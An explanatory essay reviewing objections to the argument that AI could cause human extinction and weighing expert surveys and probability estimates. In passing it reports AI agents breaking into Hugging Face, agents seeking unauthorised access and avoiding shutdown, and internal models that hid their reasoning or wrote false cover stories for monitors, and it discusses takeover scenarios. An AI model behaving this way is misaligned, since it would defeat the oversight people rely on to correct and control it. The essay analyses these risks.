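Most critics of the extinction argument dispute one of its premises. Others think the question itself is a mistake, because it relies on a confused idea of intelligence, ignores how societies adopt technology, serves the companies that build AI, or can't be tested. These critics give good reasons to distrust confident forecasts of doom, and some of their proposals would make AI safer, but they do not show that the risk is negligible.

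### Is intelligence a single scale?

Bostrom and others sometimes draw intelligence as a line, with a small animal near one end, a genius further along, and a superintelligence far beyond. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, a WIRED article, Kelly (2017) argues that no such line exists. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, because they think in different ways. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that could do everything would do each task worse than a specialised machine. Machines as a group can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

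The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She called it a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as a step along a continuum towards general intelligence. She also doubted that pure reasoning could be separated from the emotions and culture that shape people's thinking and goals. If she is right, the orthogonality thesis is doubtful, because a machine could not have more of what makes people clever and still pursue any goal at all.

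The best reply is that winning a contest does not require being better at everything. People can't outrun a cheetah or follow a scent like a dog, yet they decide what happens to cheetahs and dogs, because they are better at planning, cooperating and making tools. An AI system would likewise need only the abilities that help it gain control, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering.

Kelly's point that no single physical machine can do everything also supports concern about extinction. A person with a crane, a car and a rifle can do far more than a person without them, and an AI system could use specialised programs and other people's robots in the same way.

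### Do uneven abilities make AI safer?

A serious gap in a system's abilities could make it much less dangerous, but only while the system can't find help to fill that gap. To take an invented example, suppose that taking control has five stages, each requiring a different skill, and that a system has a 90 percent chance of getting through each one. It would succeed about 59 percent of the time. If its chance at one stage were only 10 percent, its overall chance would fall below 7 percent. But if it could pay or trick someone into handling that stage, with a 70 percent chance of success, its overall chance would rise to about 46 percent.

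Uneven abilities also make the danger harder to predict. A system could become superhuman at hacking while its judgement was still poor. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 misjudged how a grader would check their work, which made the attack pointless, but they still broke into a well-defended company.

Even a large advantage in intelligence doesn't always bring success. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, observes that Einstein would have struggled to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered. But European sealers and settlers with simpler weapons had already wiped out the emus of King Island, Kangaroo Island and Tasmania, where the birds had much less room to escape than on the mainland. The army also soon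 gave up. A superintelligence might fail for similar reasons, but people could not count on it to give up.

### A mathematician's doubts

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. Later that month, Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) called fears of extinction widely exaggerated. Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that many of the new results are correct, but thinks that standard measures of intelligence leave out some of the most important human abilities, such as choosing a worthwhile goal, knowing when to abandon it, and inventing a concept that changes the problem.

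Klainerman illustrates the last of these with a nineteenth-century example. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions, and his ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman sees no evidence that machines can invent concepts like Galois's. Current systems improve their performance on objectives that people supply, and he asks what objective could have led such a system from Newton's physics to general relativity.

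Klainerman also doubts that AI will improve itself without human help. He compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals, which biologists have been trying to do for seventy years. They have produced many of the parts, but reactions that work separately can fail when combined. He thinks AI systems that improve some of their own components may be just as far from a self-sustaining process.

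The comparison is a useful warning against adding up partial successes. But AI developers already have a working system to improve, so their task is more like breeding an animal than creating life. Epoch AI's test, in which two leading models failed to match a new training method devised by humans, is better support for Klainerman's doubts about invention. The result is a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is imminent. It is less reassuring about other dangers, because a machine that could only solve well-defined problems might still be very good at finding flaws in a computer network.

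Part of Klainerman's case depends on his belief that the mind has access to a reality beyond the physical world. Chalmers's reply to Searle applies here too: a machine that acts like a superintelligence is dangerous whatever it lacks inside. Klainerman also calls it absurd to expect a machine to settle humanity's moral disagreements. But preventing extinction doesn't require settling them, since nearly all people agree that AI should not kill everyone.

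Klainerman thinks the urgent dangers come from people who use AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or exercise force. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) similarly distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Yet Klainerman, who considers the goal of building machines that surpass people in every way a fantasy, advises companies to build powerful tools instead. MIRI also wants companies not to build such machines, but it fears that someone will succeed.

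### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology, and expect it to change the world, but over decades and under human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

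They argue that the debate should be about power instead of intelligence, where power means the ability to change one's surroundings. People became powerful mainly through better knowledge and tools, not better brains. AI is another tool, so the right comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. They accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but think people can prevent a capable system from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

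One reason is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they saw little benefit. The large gains came decades later, after they had reorganised their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for no more than 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, are cautious because of past failures. The American company Epic sold them a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

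Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use the extra time to build controls. Operators can give each system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs. They can also test a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they considered giving it a factory. A system might behave well only until it had enough power, but *AI as Normal Technology* calls such deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for lies.

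### Could people keep up?

Learning from failures works only if the failures happen early and leave someone to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include steamboats, mining and aviation, which became safer partly through regulation. Boiler explosions and plane crashes killed people, but others were still alive to write better rules. A superintelligence that hid its intentions until it could win might not give people a second chance.

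Companies might also be less careful than the essay predicts. The essay argues that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and cites Waymo, which had the best safety record in self-driving cars and outlasted more reckless rivals. But a car crash is visible and easy to trace to the manufacturer. The essay acknowledges that market forces worked much less well in social media, where harm is hard to trace. It also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to act quickly may be strongest.

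The disagreement is also about whether people using AI will keep outperforming AI alone. In chess they no longer do, because a person working with a strong program can hardly do better than follow its advice. Narayanan and Kapoor think few other activities are like this. They argue that speed rarely matters, and that in fields such as election forecasting, people are already close to the limit that chance places on accuracy. If they are right, a human-level mind running at high speed would have far less power than the speed claim suggests.

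Narayanan and Kapoor make this view testable by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI outdid professional canvassers at raising money for charity, is evidence against the second prediction. It doesn't quite refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. But the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human speed and length, which suggests that working at a human pace can be a handicap in persuasion, where they expected people to be near the limit.

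### The normal-technology view since 2026

In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is "some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. That is a large exception, because many people who fear extinction expect one. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He thinks AI will keep improving fastest at tasks with checkable answers, and creativity is very hard to check. Even a self-improving system would meet limits outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

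The talk also reports that AI agents have become much more accurate in about two years, but only 5 to 10 percentage points more reliable. Reliability includes succeeding every time on the same task and coping with small changes. Unreliability helps explain why businesses are slow to automate important work, but it would matter less to an attacker, who could have thousands of agents try to break into a network and would need only one to succeed.

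After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, set out "a middle ground" between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They write that people in AI safety have largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment. The security side of that middle ground has some merit, because better isolation of the agents and a firmer response to the June alert might have prevented the attack without changing the agents' goals.

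However, the incident also raises a problem for the original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which says that AI's risks arise mainly when people use AI systems, not while companies develop them. Most of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Slow adoption could not have protected Hugging Face, because the model attacked before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted it.

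In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that make society more resilient, which they prefer to giving governments extraordinary powers over AI. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Unger and Narayanan argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) that AI can develop in ways that help people work instead of replacing them, but that Silicon Valley's dominant programme is almost entirely about automating human labour. People would therefore have to work for human control against strong commercial pressure.

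*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* has stayed popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't make its argument wrong, just as a taste for apocalyptic stories wouldn't make the extinction argument wrong.

### Who gains from the warning?

Some critics think talk of extinction helps the AI companies. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) calls it a story the industry has imposed. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) says technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful the product is, and could persuade governments to adopt rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

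El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the extinction thesis works mainly as an ideological distraction. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said that a few companies were concentrating economic and computing power while public conversation was "diverted toward science-fiction scenarios". He also blames a financial bubble in which investors have spent heavily on chips that quickly lose value.

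There is good reason to be suspicious of companies that warn about a danger and then offer to manage it. But Turing gave a version of this warning in 1951, when there was no AI industry to profit from it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks, and MIRI calls for a policy that would end the companies' most ambitious projects. A company that expects strict regulation may also have a financial reason to play the danger down, as tobacco companies did.

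Concern about extinction could be reasonable even if AI is a financial bubble. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet still transformed the economy. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, grant that AI leaders who call for a slowdown may have selfish reasons, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The companies' motives are a better reason not to let them write the rules than to doubt that AI is dangerous.

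### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The objection is stronger when it is about which risks get attention. In March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the letter dwelt on imagined future risks and ignored harm already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of fake media, and the concentration of power. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but says more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources.

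Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

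This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes the public worry less about others. But reading a few headlines is very different from seeing years of news coverage. The experiments also measured people's opinions, not how foundations spend their money or how politicians spend their time, and a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software.

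Policies that address compatible concerns can also conflict. *AI as Normal Technology* says that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but would worsen the concentration of power that many critics fear. Making AI widely available would have the opposite effects. Other measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents and admit independent inspectors, would help with both problems. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* finds another point of agreement when it asks why private companies should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction.

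### Can anyone test the claim?

The extinction argument sometimes comes close to fitting every possible observation, which would make it worthless as a prediction. If bad behavior shows that an AI system is misaligned, and good behavior may mean that it is waiting for a chance to misbehave, then no behavior can count as evidence that the system is safe.

The argument is not all like that, however. The table takes its main parts in turn.

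| Part of the argument | What would count against it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces unintended goals | Better-trained agents stop breaking rules, even when they believe nobody is checking | Agents from several companies broke rules, though developers have corrected many specific faults |
| Agents seek extra access and avoid being shut down when this serves their goals | Agents on long tasks pass up unauthorised access that would help them | Mostly supportive, though some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs |
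| AI speeds up its own development | AI does more of the research, but progress gets no faster | METR found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, but the cause is disputed |
| People could not stop a superintelligence | People stop one. Until then, tests can only show how well they control weaker systems | No direct evidence |
| Its victory would kill everyone | People survive after AI has taken control | No direct evidence |

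The objection is partly right. The first three parts are ordinary predictions that researchers can test on present systems, but they can't directly test the last two, which turn a serious problem into extinction, until it may be too late.

El Louadi argues that people should be more sceptical of an intelligence explosion because nobody has observed one in the sixty years since Good described it. But in Good's argument, the explosion begins once machines can design better machines than people can, and no machine could do that in 2025. Good's argument and its critics' view both implied that there would be no explosion by then, so its absence is little evidence for either.

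El Louadi also presents evidence of diminishing returns. Between 2021 and 2025, annual spending on AI research rose towards a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But by 2025 the best models were scoring around 90 percent, so gains had to shrink because few questions were left to get right.

The nature of the disagreement also suggests that evidence could help. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about extinction and other existential risks from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides mainly disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, and seldom about present facts. Disputes about AI companionship depended more on values and definitions. New evidence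 can resolve a dispute about causes more easily than a dispute about values. However, podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and they may not give their full reasoning in an interview.

### Religion and science fiction

Kelly calls superhuman AI "a religious idea at this moment and not a scientific one", and compares its believers to islanders who waited for aircraft to return with gifts. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that self-improving AI is a science-fiction trope.

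Idle Words gives the most careful version of this objection. Suppose visitors in strange robes come to the door and argue brilliantly that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener who can't find the flaw might still be wise to say no, because groups like this have a poor record. The talk suggests treating clever arguments about superintelligence with the same caution.

This is a sound reason to discount a long chain of reasoning, especially one that leads to an extraordinary conclusion. But the record of failed prophecies is less informative than it looks, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Some science fiction also comes true. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read it, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Kelly himself says the chance of a superhuman AI is above zero and agrees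 that people should try to make AI share their values.

Scientists can still investigate a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could show whether it is, so on their definition people should investigate it. Their example is an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers kept watching it until they could rule out a collision.

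The same talk that compares AI fears to a cult opens with a fear of extinction that scientists did investigate. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They could not safely test this, so they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems acquire goals or of what a superintelligence could do. Without one, people who expect extinction can't prove their case, and the companies trying to build a superintelligence can't calculate a margin of safety.

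## How likely do experts think extinction is, and what probability is worth acting on?

AI scientists surveyed in 2023 typically gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects put the chance of extinction from AI below half a percent, while a few researchers consider it nearly certain. None of these estimates is reliable enough to settle the question. But even the forecasters' figure is high enough to justify research and preparation. Halting development would require a higher probability and some confidence that the halt would work.

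### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of those AI Impacts contacted took part.

One group of experts estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second group's answer should have been no higher than the first's.

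Another question asked people to imagine AI that outperforms humans at every task, and to divide 100 percent probability among the possible results. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction.

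Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been skewed towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads it, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made people underrate its methods. The low response rate still leaves a lot of room for error. If none of the researchers who ignored the survey would have given an extremely bad result a 10 percent chance, the true share would be about 6 percent instead of 38. If all of them would have, it would be about 91 percent. Neither extreme is realistic, but the survey can't show where the true share falls between them.

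The answers are also three years old, and few respondents had seen an AI agent do a day's work unsupervised. Grace ran another survey in 2024, and the FAQ described its results as "coming soon". More recent surveys have mostly asked about other things. Axios reports one by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies didn't change course. That is much higher than 5 percent and covers a much shorter period, but it includes catastrophes that would leave nearly everyone alive.

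### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a tournament to find out whether experts would agree if they had time to argue. The tournament brought together 169 people, according to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in predicting political and economic events. They exchanged evidence for four months and could earn money by persuading one another.

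By the end of the tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. The estimates for extinction from all causes were 6 percent and 1 percent, which some summaries, including EA Crux Project's, mistakenly give as the figures for AI.

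Individual answers differed even more than the medians. Seven people answered exactly zero. Among the rest, 5 percent put the risk from AI at about one in a million or lower, and another 5 percent put it at 37 percent or higher.

Each group has a weakness. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to predicting something that has never happened. The specialists knew more about AI, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers. The groups still disagreed after four months of argument, which suggests that neither was simply unaware of what the other knew.

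The institute has since set up a larger project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes three rounds of questions since June 2025, which cover progress in AI, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects, but not extinction. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they seem to have taken it seriously. Their answers may eventually show who understands the technology best.

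### What researchers said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about later systems that might improve themselves. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

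Hubinger's estimate therefore combines a forecast of how soon superintelligence will arrive with a judgement about how dangerous it would be. If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, and that only a superintelligence could kill everyone, he must put the chance of extinction above 20 percent if it does arrive. Someone who agreed with him about the danger but expected slower progress could give a much lower figure for the decade.

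Other researchers also commented, though headlines tended to omit the differences between their statements. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to extinction, and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects several more statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability for literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Alex Turner, who had proved the theorems about power-seeking and had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares in the company for a 1 percent better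 chance of survival, which is some evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right about the risk.

In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but loss of control is a different outcome, which people might survive.

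Estimates from other well-known people vary much more widely. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99 percent and Elon Musk at around 20 percent. It also includes Yann LeCun, who says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The table lists some of the main estimates and the events they describe.

| Who gave the estimate | What would happen | By when | Probability |
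|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median, different wording) | The same, because people lose control of AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 (median) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 (median) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
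| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | No limit | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |

Hubinger's estimate for ten years is more than three times the AI specialists' estimate for most of a century. He had seen four more years of progress than they had, including Anthropic's unreleased work. His estimate is also that of one person who chose to speak, while theirs is the median answer from a group the institute recruited.

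### Unease inside the laboratories

A later report suggests that Hubinger's worry was not unusual among his colleagues, although it gives no probabilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, these models had been hard or impossible to contain or control. Some also hid their reasoning, or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

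Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face, carried out mostly by copies of an unreleased model, supports that.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a tiny share of the companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The report is important because its sources know about systems that outsiders can't examine. It is evidence that control is getting harder. But an employee could think a model is too dangerous to release because it might help criminals break into banks, and still think there is almost no chance of extinction.

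### Why the numbers are weak evidence

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that estimates of AI extinction have no such basis, since nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold argues that when someone with Hubinger's job title says "10 percent", the public takes it for an expert measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10 to 20 percent, has said that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The criticism applies equally to low estimates, such as the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. They had no record of past extinctions to work from either, and the decimal places do not make their figure more precise than "about one in ten".

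Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the short-term predictions of a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The group's median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Pessimism about the long run therefore did not stop these forecasters from judging the near future sensibly, but their success is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people.

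Survey results depend heavily on who answers. Epoch AI describes the same group roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Among AI Impacts' respondents, only 38 percent gave such outcomes a chance of 10 percent or more. An organisation could get either result by choosing where to advertise its survey.

A question's wording can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents gave a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they answered as "1 in X", with the odds of some familiar events as examples, the estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many people probably use "5 percent" to mean "unlikely", without an exact quantity in mind. AI Impacts' respondents were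 inconsistent too, though AI specialists should be better at this than most people. According to EA Crux Project, their mean estimates ran from 9 to 19.4 percent on questions that seem similar.

The usual shorthand for these guesses, "p(doom)", also has no fixed meaning. Some people use it for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith's calculation, for instance, estimates the chance that people lose power, not that they die. A researcher who gives 10 percent for AI Impacts' combined outcome, and thinks people would survive in four cases out of five, gives extinction only 2 percent. A newspaper could fairly report either that this researcher thinks AI will probably not kill everyone or that they see a 1-in-10 chance of it ruining the future.

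### Why experts disagree

Koçak and colleagues, who attributed the dispute mainly to disagreements about forecasts and causes, also compared what LeCun and Yampolskiy said in separate podcast interviews. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology similarly. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences improving alongside it. A personal AI assistant would screen out manipulative messages, as a spam filter does, and new discoveries would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require extremely complicated software to run for a century or more without a single error. The first serious error might leave no chance to correct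 it.

LeCun's argument depends on defenders getting a second chance, so it would fail if one early mistake could be fatal. Yampolskiy's argument depends on an extremely high standard. The risk can be small without a guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong, just as flying is safe even though no airline can guarantee that its planes will never crash. Evidence about how capable systems respond to correction would help with both questions, but it might not persuade either man. Koçak and colleagues note that in an earlier project, small groups of experts with opposing views spent months together and hardly changed their views.

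Experts may also disagree partly because they have read different things. In 2025 Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent replied. Of those who replied, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) concludes that researchers who aren't worried simply haven't studied the question.

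Field's results don't establish that learning about AI safety makes people more concerned. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it, so their concern could equally explain their knowledge. Some critics, such as Thorstad and Gallow, know the argument very well and still reject much of it. The survey does show that "most AI researchers think" carries less authority than it seems to, because many of them are experts in building AI systems but know little about the arguments over where those systems might lead.

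### What is the expected loss?

A decision under uncertainty depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. There are about 8 billion people, so a 1 percent chance that everyone dies has an expected loss of 80 million lives. By this measure, the risk counts for as much as a disaster certain to kill 80 million people.

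The table also shows what it would be worth to remove one-hundredth of the risk, for example by lowering it from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, assuming a research programme could do this for $1 billion.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the programme | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10% | 800 million | 8 million | $125 |

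The programme's effectiveness is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if that guess were far too high. If the programme were 100 times less effective and the risk were 0.1 percent, each life saved would cost $1.25 million. American regulators commonly accept safety rules that cost several times as much for each death they prevent. Whether the true risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent therefore matters little to the case for research, though it matters far more for measures with costs large enough to weigh against millions of lives.

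These figures leave out everyone who might be born later. Counting those people would make extinction look vastly worse, and doing so leads to the main objection to this kind of reasoning.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a billion billion lives by magic. You don't believe it, but you can't prove that the chance is zero. If it is even one in a trillion, the expected benefit is a million lives, so by this calculation you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". The calculation is a poor guide to action because it can justify anything if the promise is large enough.

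Arguments about extinction can go wrong in the same way when they count future generations. If a quadrillion people might one day live, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of a million lives, and almost any sacrifice would seem reasonable. If we count only people alive today, the same chance has an expected loss of eight lives, which nobody would restructure an industry to prevent. Counting only the living limits the possible loss, so a tiny probability can no longer justify an enormous sacrifice.

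The research programme suggests a rough point at which the objection stops applying. At a risk of one in a million, the programme would save 80 lives on average at a cost of $12.5 million each, which is around the most that regulators usually accept. At lower risks, the case for it depends on future generations or on a far more effective programme. At one in a thousand, the cost per life is a thousand times lower and the objection no longer applies. Governments already act on dangers of this size. Scher and colleagues observe that the nuclear industry, among others, takes stringent precautions against accidents whose probability is hundreds of times lower than 10 percent and which would kill millions of times fewer people than extinction.

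Among the tournament's participants who gave a figure above zero, only about one in twenty put the chance of extinction from AI as low as one in a million, so most of the sceptics there could not use this objection. They could still object that someone made the number up. Anyone can attach a 1 percent chance to a frightening story, and multiplying it by 8 billion people adds no evidence that the story is true. Answering that objection requires evidence for the steps of the argument. Investigators have seen AI agents pursue unintended goals and get past their restrictions, which is more evidence than the stranger with the magic can offer, but nobody has observed the later steps.

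### Research, preparation and halting

People who take the risk seriously can favour different policies. Research requires the least confidence that the danger is serious, because it costs relatively little and remains useful if the danger turns out to be small. Any estimate of the risk well above one in a million is enough to justify it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the capabilities and risks of advanced models. The quality of this research depends on how much access companies allow. Maxwell reports that the institute had recently tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its public release, but that Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1 with organisations outside the United States.

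Preparation means creating ways to slow or stop AI development before anyone knows whether they will be needed. It is more burdensome than research because it may involve inspectors, new laws and the disclosure of commercial secrets. A probability of extinction between 0.1 and 1 percent seems sufficient to justify it. Households insure against fires that strike fewer than one home in a hundred each year, even though they can usually recover from a fire and no one could recover from extinction.

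In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for this kind of preparation. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), requests American support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that these tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who opposes a slowdown today could therefore sign the statement.

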